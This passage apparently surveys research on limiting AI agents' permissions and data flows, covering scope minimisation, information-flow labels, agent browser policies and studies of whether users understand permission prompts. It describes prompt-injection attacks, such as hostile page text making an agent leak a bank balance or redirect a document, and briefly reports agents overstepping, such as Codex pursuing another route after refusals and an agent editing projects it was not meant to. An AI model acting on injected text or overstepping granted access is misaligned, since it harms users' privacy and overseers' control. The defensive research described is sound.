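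Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always minimise the total number of calls allowed. Suppose a plan needs two calls, A and B. One scope allows A and two other calls, another allows B and three others, and a third allows both A and B plus three others. Choosing separately would select the first two scopes, which together allow seven calls, while the third alone allows five. The problem is common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls can be authorised in more than one way.

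MiniScope treats the choice as an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which, here, every decision is yes or no. Let xᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of calls that v allows. For each planned call i, let Cᵢ be the set of scopes that allow it. The problem is to

minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ, summed over all scopes v,

subject to

Σ xᵥ ≥ 1, summed over the scopes v in Cᵢ, for every planned call i.

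MiniScope looks for the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that includes at least one scope for each planned call. If the user has already granted some scopes, it fixes their xᵥ at 1 and finds the additional scopes with the lowest total weight.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests written by a language model for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared it with simply asking a model to choose the scopes. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set of scopes for 70% to 83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20% to 34%. On average, the models' choices allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many calls as MiniScope's. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. In the tests that involved several services, the most accurate model cost about six cents more per request.

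These scores need some care because the researchers treated MiniScope's own answer as correct, and the models are now old. The comparison with commercial products is more informative. Zhu and colleagues listed what the ChatGPT and Claude connectors could do for their users and calculated which scopes those features required. Six of the nine connectors they compared had requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading, but its scopes allowed 50 calls, including some that could change or delete emails, when 32 calls would have been enough. Its Google Calendar connector had access to 12 calls and needed 5.

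MiniScope measures a scope's size by counting the calls it allows, which is a weakness for privacy because it ignores whose data those calls return. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. Both allow the same calls, so MiniScope gives them the same size, although most users would not consider them equivalent.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In about 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, at least two sets of permissions were each enough to do the task. No permission could be removed from either set, and each allowed something the other did not. For Google the figure was 3.2%. Xu did not observe real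 agents, so the percentages don't show how often users meet this problem.

One of Xu's cases involves BigQuery, Google's service for large databases. To read a project's basic details, an agent can use a scope that allows 286 calls across 10 services, including some that write data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 calls across 27 services. With its usual formula, MiniScope would select the first because it allows fewer calls, but someone who mainly fears damage would prefer the second. Developers can replace the formula, but then they decide which risk matters more. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request, which leaves the decision with the user but makes the prompt longer.

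### The twelve tabs under four grants

Six of the twelve tabs in the hotel example show private content: the webmail, the bank, the health portal, the work document, the calendar and the shopping basket. The other six (the two hotels, the map, the news article, the forum thread and the recipe) would look much the same to a stranger if the user is not signed in to those sites. The table counts what an assistant could read under four permission grants. The third column applies to an agent that can open new pages and has no other restrictions.

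| Grant | Private tabs it can read | Private accounts it could open by itself | Can it find the airline's message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tabs | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| All tabs except blocked financial sites | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| The two hotel tabs, chosen by the user | 0 | Up to 6 | Not from those tabs |
| A separate profile with no sign-ins | 0 | 0 | No |

The financial blocklist blocks only the bank tab. If it also covered medical sites, four private tabs would remain readable. To block them all, the user would have to list all six private sites and remember to add new ones, whereas choosing the hotel tabs takes two clicks.

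Choosing tabs and using a separate profile give the same count in the second column, and an assistant that only reads is equally harmless under both. The protection differs for an agent. When the user only chooses tabs, the browser is still signed in, so an agent may be able to open the user's webmail even though nobody attached that tab. Whether it can depends on the product's other checks, such as Google's gating function or a prompt for each new site. A separate profile has no signed-in session for the agent to use.

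### When nobody knows in advance what the task needs

The two grants that expose no private tabs also don't cover the airline's message, and a plan made at the start of the task wouldn't include it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that agents are valuable because they can adapt as they go, so developers are tempted to give them broad access from the beginning.

An assistant can instead start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to tools, recommends this. Xu's results suggest that this approach grants little unnecessary access. Across 23,448 task sequences built from Google's tables, an agent that acquired permissions one step at a time ended with the smallest sufficient set in about 99% of cases. So a developer doesn't need to foresee the whole task to keep the total access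 small.

But an assistant can ask only for information it knows it lacks. If it sees only two hotel pages, it has no reason to suspect that the flight has been rescheduled. It could ask whether the travel dates are still correct, which requires no further access and might remind the user to check. If the user then wants help searching their email, they can grant access to less than the whole mailbox. *Authorization Architectures* recommends limiting what a tool may search for and how much of the result reaches the model. For example, a search limited to the airline's name could return one message without letting the assistant read the clinic's letters.

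Each new permission request interrupts the user. Zhu and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by simulating three months of Gmail use with MiniScope. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. A simulated user who judged each request with security in mind had to confirm a quarter as often with MiniScope as with a system that asked separately about every kind of call. MiniScope reduces prompts by grouping calls, so each approval also permits calls that the task may never need. No real people took part, so the simulation measures how often prompts would appear, not how well people would answer them.

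Users can also undo limits on access. MiniScope lets them allow a scope once, for the session or always, and someone who chooses "always" to stop the interruptions grants the standing access that the system was meant to avoid. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. This sets how often users are asked but does little to specify what each task will read. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed 21 proposed systems and found none that combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

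### One hostile page among the chosen tabs

Suppose the user remembers the flight and adds the webmail to the two hotel tabs. The assistant still can't read the bank or the health portal, but the three chosen tabs are not protected from each other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that when an agent can read several tabs from different origins at once, a successful prompt injection lets a hostile page steal data from the others. A guest's review on a hotel page could therefore put the user's mail at risk, even though the user chose every tab deliberately and the software read only those tabs.

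MiniScope has the same limit. If the user has approved reading mail, it will not stop a misled agent from reading a different message, because both reads use the same call and scope. Protection within the chosen set has to come from controls on where content can go after the assistant reads it. For this task, the user can also keep the webmail out of the set, open the airline's email themselves, and type the new arrival date into the chat.

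## How can design limit where content goes after it has been read?

A user who types the arrival date into the chat keeps the mailbox out of the hotel comparison, but some requests require access to it. Suppose a friend emails to ask about parking at the hotel, and the user tells the assistant to reply with details from the hotel's website. The assistant then has to read private mail, read an untrusted web page and send a message, all in one task. This meets all three conditions for data theft, and choosing tabs more carefully removes none of them. The software can still control what goes into the reply and who receives it.

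The main technique for limiting where content goes is information-flow control. The software labels each piece of content by how secret and how trustworthy it is, carries the labels through every step of the task, and checks them before sending any message, form or web request. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics behind this in 1976.

### Labels that travel with the content

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted the technique to AI agents at Microsoft. Their secrecy label can list who may receive a piece of content, and their trust label records whether an outsider could have tampered with it. Text that draws on several sources takes the strictest label among them. If R(x) is the set of people and services that may receive x, then a text z based on x and y has

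R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

so only recipients entitled to both sources may receive the result. In the same way, z counts as trusted only if x and y are both trusted.

Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send content only if every recipient belongs to that content's set R. Costa and colleagues point out that the second rule limits what a prompt injection can achieve, though it doesn't prevent one by itself.

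In an invented example, a user's bank tab shows a €310 charge from an unfamiliar company. The user asks the agent to find the company's website and ask through its contact form what the charge was for.

| Step | Trusted? | Who may receive the content |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the bank tab | Yes | The user and the bank |
| It reads the unknown website's contact page | No | Anyone |
| The model writes a message after reading both | No | The user and the bank |
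| The agent is about to put the message into the contact form | No | The website is not on the list, so the software stops and asks |

The user now sees the text and its destination. If the message contains only the date and amount of the charge, the user can release it, a step that security researchers call declassification. If hidden text on the contact page had led the model to add the account balance, the software would have stopped that message too, even if it had not detected the injection. Because the software stops both messages for the same reason, the user still has to tell a legitimate message from one altered by an injection.

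Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a check of this kind into BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. Their system, SOPGuard, labels what the agent reads with the page's origin and passes the label on to whatever the agent writes from it. SOPGuard asks the user before the agent puts that text into a page from another origin. In the researchers' own benchmark, it reduced unauthorised transfers to zero and added 2% to 6% to the running time. They counted a transfer only if the data arrived in exactly the expected form, so the result is weaker evidence for paraphrased data.

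### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

Under strict labelling, once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted page, everything it writes afterwards is also labelled untrusted, so the first rule forbids any consequential action for the rest of the task. One remedy is to keep the page away from the part of the agent that makes decisions.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a design that Willison first proposed in 2023. One model plans the task and can use tools, without seeing untrusted content. A second, quarantined model has no tools. It reads the untrusted content and returns its result under a name such as "email summary 1". The planner can refer to the result by that name in later steps without seeing the text.

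Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. Hostile text in the notes can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the assistant sends the document there.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap with labels. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, which might fetch the notes, extract the address, find the document and send it. A separate interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources. Bob's address came from untrusted notes, so the interpreter asks the user before sending the document, unless the user's rules already mark that address as trusted.

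CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything, so it has difficulty with tasks whose next step depends on what an email contains. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides content from the planner only when that content would make the planner's label stricter. The planner can open a hidden item, but its label then becomes stricter.

FIDES can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden item in a fixed format. To decide whether to create a calendar event, the planner may need only a yes or no answer about whether an email contains a meeting request. Hostile text can pass almost no new instructions through a yes or no, so a rule can allow the planner to act on the answer. The quarantined model can then put the meeting's details directly into the calendar request without showing them to the planner.

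### What the protection costs in finished tasks

These designs have done very well against attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used in the PAuth research. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

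Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding content from the planner was not enough on its own. The table shows the downside of the checks when nobody was attacking. All three agents used GPT-4o.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
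|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent about 84%. Some of the loss came from the model, which confused the names of hidden items or opened them unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

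The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the hostile text could be. Designers of a real product wouldn't know this. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but not how often a designer would get the labels right on the open web.

If a person can approve a blocked action, the task can continue. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent needs such approval. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and rules, so that it can try to plan actions that comply with them. It also lets the user endorse a piece of content, or declare it trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

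Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole set). The researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval, without involving real users, and assumed that a person would approve them when the task was legitimate.

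Endorsement also makes a single mistake more harmful, because a user who endorses an email without noticing a hostile line in it has approved whatever that line leads the agent to do. Kolluri and colleagues did not include an equivalent shortcut for secrecy. They argue that whether private information may leave depends too much on the situation for one general approval, so PRUDENTIA prompts the user separately for each action that would release it.

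AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works, and defences built on GPT-4o lost much more of their usefulness on it than on AgentDojo. The hotel comparison is closer to AgentDyn's tasks, because the airline's message changes the dates halfway through.

### Checking what the browser sends

CaMeL and FIDES work best when every tool has a fixed meaning, such as "send email". But an agent in a browser clicks and types, and the same click can open a message or delete it, depending on the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, but a fake cookie notice could still mislead the agent, even with an added check that compared two views of the page. A later system, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared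 with 22 for the adapted CaMeL.

A browser can check the requests that an agent's clicks produce instead of interpreting the clicks themselves. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this with the site-supplied policies mentioned in the previous section. Whatever the agent clicks, placing an order or deleting a project normally sends the website an HTTP request, the standard message from a browser to a server. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". A language model picks the policies the user's task needs, the user confirms them, and a browser extension blocks requests they don't allow.

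One ceLLMate policy lets the agent place an Amazon order only if the total is below a limit the user has set. An agent could get around a $50 limit by placing two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, a site for managing code, such as deleting projects or stealing access keys. The active policies allowed the agent only to read issues (reports and requests about a project) and write on them, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load. In a separate test, three models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in every category. One error was confusing a wish list with a shopping cart.

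All 12 attacks needed an action that the policies did not allow. ceLLMate doesn't track where text came from, so it would not have stopped an agent from posting a secret as a comment on an issue. In the bank example, it could prevent the agent from making a transfer. But the user has asked the agent to write to the unknown website, so a message containing the balance could get through unless a policy also covered its content. FIDES is better suited to such cases because its rules depend on where the message's content came from.

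### When the provider is one of the recipients

Most of these systems try to keep data from outsiders, but the company that runs the model may see everything the agent reads. CaMeL could reduce this exposure. Willison notes that its quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer, so that the planning model's provider receives the request but not the content of the mail.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that treats the provider as an outside party. GAAP stores private details under names such as "date of birth". If the user asks to check in for a flight, the model writes a plan that refers to the date of birth by name, and GAAP inserts the value when the plan runs. The model sees the date itself only if the user has agreed to share it with the provider.

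Each permission in GAAP pairs one item with one recipient, such as a passport number with an airline. GAAP stores the user's permission decisions and logs what it has sent to whom. If the user later asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP uses the log to warn that the confirmation may contain the passport number.

Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks against GAAP on each of 20 tasks, and none succeeded. Two defences that relied on a model's judgement each let five of the seven through on at least some tasks. On AgentDyn, GAAP's task success rate was 10% below that of an unprotected agent, while CaMeL completed no tasks, according to a result cited by Stanley and colleagues. GAAP does better than CaMeL because it can make a new plan after seeing some of the results, and the new plan inherits the labels of everything the model has seen. These usefulness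 tests assumed that the user would approve every disclosure, so they don't measure what happens when people refuse.

The protection makes the agent slower and more expensive. GAAP took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and running the two benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25. It also asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, nearly half of them about sharing data with the model. When it didn't remember the user's earlier answers, it asked an average of 3.8.

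GAAP has to treat the user's own words as public because they go straight to the model. It therefore asks users to write "given my age" instead of stating their age, which is an unnatural habit. It also protects only secrecy, so a hostile page could still make the agent book the wrong room without sending private data to anyone the user had not approved.

### The simpler measures in products

An ordinary product might let the agent fill in a form but leave the user to submit it. However, a page's own code can submit the form as soon as the text is in it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a hostile page could use such a form to collect data. To prevent this, the software has to stop the agent before it types. SOPGuard does this, and Anthropic's rule that Claude asks before entering potentially sensitive information also applies before the agent types.

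The lists of permitted sites in Claude, ChatGPT and Chrome help less here. In the bank example, the list has to include both the bank and the unknown website, so it can't stop data from passing between them. It can keep the data away from a third site, unless the data leaves in a permitted web search, as in Trail of Bits' test.

Confirmation before sending is the most common measure. Kolluri and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot Chat runs read-only tools automatically but requires the user's approval for others. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, while its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no such settings. A confirmation prompt needs no labels or site policies, and it can stop a mistake as well as an attack. But if the prompt shows only "Submit this form?",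 the user has to find out for themselves that the text contains a bank balance. GAAP prompts the user to decide whether a particular file should go to a particular address, which it can do because it has tracked the file.

| Measure | Could it stop the balance from reaching the unknown website? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The user submits the form | Only if the page doesn't send the text first | Possible in any product that lets the user take over |
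| A list of permitted sites | No, because the task needs both sites | In products |
| Confirmation before sending | Yes, if the user reads the message and objects | In products |
| CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA | Yes, with correct labels and rules | Research software |
| SOPGuard | Yes, if the user refuses the transfer | Modified version of BrowserOS |
| ceLLMate | Only with a policy that covers the message's content | Prototype Chrome extension |
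| GAAP | Yes, unless the user has approved this disclosure | Prototype run from a command line |

The commercial agents examined in *How Agents Ask for Permission* relied mainly on user approval or automatic reviewers. Their code is not public, so the study could not rule out that some of them also track labels internally.

### Wrong labels, missing policies and revealing summaries

Even a bank's page contains text from strangers. A charge's description may have been written by the merchant, so the software should mark the description as untrusted and the amount as trusted. On a hotel's website, it would have to separate the hotel's own text from guests' reviews. For a test on imitation Reddit and GitLab sites, Kolluri and colleagues marked everything users had posted as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted. PRUDENTIA then blocked every attack and needed no approvals, but the only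 tasks were to comment or vote on a post, which the agent could do without reading the post.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *SPA* (2026) warns that when each tool has its own policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap's 51 entries by hand, and a site's developers have to revise its sitemap whenever relevant functions change. GAAP needs a description of what each service does with the data it receives, and the researchers hope that volunteers will write and check these descriptions in public. Willison is wary of any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult himself even after two decades of working on application security.

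An agent's choices can also reveal private information that labels on text miss. If a user says "book the suite if I have more than €2,000 in the bank", the hotel learns something about the balance from the booking, even though it receives no text from the bank's page. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak, because a rule strict enough to stop it would block too much ordinary work. GAAP, by contrast, labels the steps that depend on a private value, so it would request permission before making the booking.

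A series of short answers can also reveal private information. One yes or no about a bank balance reveals little, but each further answer can halve the range of possible amounts. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty well-chosen questions are enough to find any whole-euro balance below a million. A rule that allows yes-or-no answers therefore also has to limit how many the agent can give.

Summaries are harder still, because a model can reword a secret. A summary can also include material the user never thought of. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, without SOPGuard, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page contained a frame from another website, and private data from that frame ended up in the text box in every trial, with no attacker involved.

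*GIF* (2026) explains that older forms of information-flow control don't specify how labels should pass through a language model, which mixes instructions, private data and earlier answers in a single computation. It proposes measuring how strongly each input influences the output. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) releases a proposed message only if a separate model judges it unrelated to the protected records. Few secrets leaked in its tests, but a misjudgment by that model would let one out.

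The cautious alternative is to give every summary the strictest label of anything the model has read. In the bank example, a filter that searched the message for the balance would miss a sentence like "the account can easily cover it". The strict label would catch that sentence, but it would also hold back a question about the company's opening hours if the model wrote it after reading the bank's page.

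## Do people understand the permission prompts they answer?

When FIDES, SOPGuard or GAAP can't determine whether a transfer is legitimate, it prompts the user to decide. Ordinary products rely on the same kind of prompt. If the user approves a leak by mistake, the software allows the transfer.

A permission prompt protects users only if they notice it, understand what it covers, foresee what could follow, and decide as they would after thinking it over. Suppose the assistant in the hotel example asks to read the open tabs. One user may read the prompt and not realise that it covers the health portal. Another may realise this but not foresee that a test result could end up in a saved chat, or reach a stranger through a hotel review containing malicious instructions. A third may know all of this and click "Allow" anyway, because the last thirty prompts were harmless.

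Most studies measure only one or two of these steps. Research on AI agents is recent and mostly covers programmers' tools, while research on phones and browsers goes back more than a decade.

### Phones and browsers

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions. Four people (17%) looked at the list. Ten knew that such lists existed but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. Three of those who knew about the lists said they used to read them but had stopped.

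The researchers also gave 302 Android users a short quiz on three permissions each, in the phone's own wording. Eight answered all three correctly. Many wrong answers were partly right, because people picked half of a permission's meaning or added powers it didn't give. Android put the permission to make phone calls under a large heading about services that cost money, and almost as many people thought the app could charge their credit card as thought it could place a call. Of those who saw the permission for full internet access, only 41% recognised that it let the app send information to its own server. People who make the same mistake about an assistant would misjudge nearly every permission they give it, since the content it reads normally goes to the provider.

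Android later replaced the list with prompts that appear when an app tries to access something, and browsers use similar prompts. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) examined prompts for notifications, location, camera and microphone in desktop Chrome, using 25,706 survey responses and 28 days of usage data from more than 100 million installations. Users allowed 14.6% of the prompts, denied 8.8%, closed 33.9% without deciding and ignored 42.7%.

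The survey appeared a few seconds after each decision. Among people who had allowed a request, 73.1% gave at least one reason that Harbach classed as rational, such as wanting a feature that needed the camera or trusting the website. The figure was 80.1% among those who had denied a request and 51.4% among those who had ignored one, even though 30.4% of that last group had not noticed the prompt.

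These results are more encouraging than those from Android, but they measure people's reasons for their decisions, not their understanding of the permission. Someone can have a good reason to allow the camera and still be wrong about when the website can use it. Respondents also picked their reasons from a list after answering the prompt, and fewer than 2% of the people invited to the survey took part.

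Users are probably more likely to notice a permission prompt from an agent than one from Chrome. Chrome attaches its prompt to the address bar and lets the user carry on with the page, whereas an agent often can't continue until the user answers. That wait also gives the user a reason to get rid of the prompt quickly.

### What programmers report about coding agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they deal with agents that edit files and run commands. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, most of them users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The table shows how those 107 described their habits. The categories overlap because someone can skim most requests and still check which file each one names.

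| Reported habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks the file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focuses on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |

The interviews help explain why people become less careful. One participant worried about permissions at first, then saw that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another read every request and found it exhausting. A third objected that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of a fast tool, and a fourth often approved requests without much thought when a deadline was close.

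People examine some requests more closely than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. These are sensible rules of thumb for someone who can't study every request, but they only work if the prompt makes clear what kind of request it is.

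Of all 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, yet 62.6% also had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing. A possible explanation from the interviews is that people felt they understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but were much less sure how the agent chose its actions, when it decided to ask, or what happened to their data. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

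Some misunderstandings were about what an answer covers. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A user who clicks "Deny" may mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and the agent may act on the narrower meaning.

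Salerno and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves and didn't watch anyone answer a prompt. They suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than reported. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The participants also all worked in software and can read commands that would mean nothing to most people, so their answers are a poor guide to how someone planning a holiday would respond.

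### Why permission to read seems safe

Of the respondents, 98.1% were more likely to grant read-only access than other kinds. This is reasonable for a programmer, because an agent that only reads can't delete a project or break a server. But read access is enough to expose a secret, such as the bank balance in the earlier example.

In the same group, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never let one into their email or other personal information. Permission to read a mailbox is read-only, which nearly everyone prefers, but it also gives access to email, which most would refuse.

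The wording of the prompt may determine which rule people apply. For a user with twelve tabs open, "Read your open tabs" and "Read your email, your bank statement and your test results" could describe the same access. The first names an operation and sounds mild, but many people who would accept it would probably refuse the second, which names the content.

The ways people check an agent's work also miss what it reads. In the survey, 73.9% said they review the changes an agent makes, but only 26.2% watch which files it reads. Reading a file doesn't change it, so reviewing changes won't show what the agent read. Several interviewees also judged a request by whether they could reverse its effects, for instance by restoring a backup. That works well for deletion, but a user can't make a test result private again after a stranger has seen it.

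Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the agent can read and search files without any review, while an automatic reviewer checks riskier steps such as running commands and fetching web pages. This design is defensible if the reviewer works, because a secret that the agent can't send out goes no further than the provider. But users get no prompt asking whether the agent may read their files.

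### What a 93% approval rate can show

According to the same post, Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many similar prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and an attentive user would approve those too. Let h be the share of requests that deserve a refusal, d the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses by mistake. The approval rate is then

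1 − h·d − (1 − h)·f

Suppose that 1% of permission requests are dangerous and that everyone approves safe requests at the same rate. Someone who refuses every dangerous request would then have an overall approval rate only one percentage point lower than someone who approves them all. The overall rate is therefore a very poor measure of how often people refuse dangerous requests, which is what matters for safety.

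Chrome users allowed only 14.6% of permission requests. But websites often ask to send notifications that nobody wants, while a coding agent usually asks for something it needs to do what the user has just requested. The low approval rate therefore doesn't show that Chrome users are more vigilant than programmers.

In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests, so they clearly don't approve everything the agent shows them. But they may reject a plan simply because they want a better one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers.

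### A dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring d requires showing people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

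Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's real users turn down 3% of all permission requests, so by that stage testers seem to have treated a dangerous command much like any other.

Results may be better in real work, because the testers had none of their own files at stake and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline over time, since people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may therefore give more of the later answers. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to support its decision to make automatic review the default. Even so, these objections would have to account for a large gap. If nearly half of programmers read requests carefully, as the practitioners'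 answers suggest, far more than one in seven should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command.

People also turn prompts off because they are tired of answering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, automatic approval was the problem. Some users turn on a mode that allows everything, and accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

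A well-rested user who reads every word still can't judge a prompt like that. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but they wouldn't make an unclear prompt clearer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared prompts with standing rules and automatic review. People explicitly approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. The simulated day contained only 18 actions, and participants were told to answer carefully, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation for those approvals.

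### Wording

Changing a prompt's wording can change people's answers without improving their understanding. Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023), in *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, showed 848 people app permission requests with positive, negative or neutral wording. For the kinds of request that people could not easily understand, negative wording made participants more willing to share their data, while positive wording made them less willing, possibly because it aroused suspicion.

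Websites that explain their permission requests tend to get more approvals, whatever the tone of the explanation. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compared about 3,600 different explanations with Chrome's data on how visitors responded. A positive tone was associated with an 18% increase in grant rates, and laying the explanation over the page before or alongside the browser's prompt with a 41% increase.

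The two studies compared different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about positive wording. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues varied the wording of app requests in an experiment, while Elbitar and colleagues compared existing websites, which differ in many ways besides wording. For example, a company that explains its requests carefully may also make more reasonable requests.

Neither result shows that people understood more. A website's owner may consider a 41% rise in approvals a success, but it's good for visitors only if they would have wanted to approve. The experiment is more worrying for AI assistants, because it found an effect exactly where people had trouble understanding the request. An assistant's vendor usually writes the prompt and benefits when the user approves. The vendor could easily add "Without your tabs, I may miss the best price" to the hotel comparison,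 and the user would learn nothing from it about the health portal.

### Timing and frequency

A permission request is easier to understand when it follows something the user has just done. But 83.9% of the Chrome prompts Harbach studied appeared when the user had not clicked or typed anything on the page in the previous five seconds. Users allowed 27.4% of location requests when they had just clicked or typed, compared with 9.0% when they had not. They were also somewhat less likely to find prompts annoying when they had just interacted with the page.

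But they were no more likely to give a rational reason for their decision, and only very slightly more certain why the website requested permission. Better timing made the requests more welcome but didn't noticeably improve understanding. The test was weak, however, because it counted any click or keystroke on the page, so it didn't test the 2012 design by Roesner and colleagues, in which the click itself grants access.

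Designers of agents also have to choose when to ask for permission during a long task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of approving everything at the end. When approval comes only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. But confirming intermediate steps interrupts people more often, and their preference for it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes that way.

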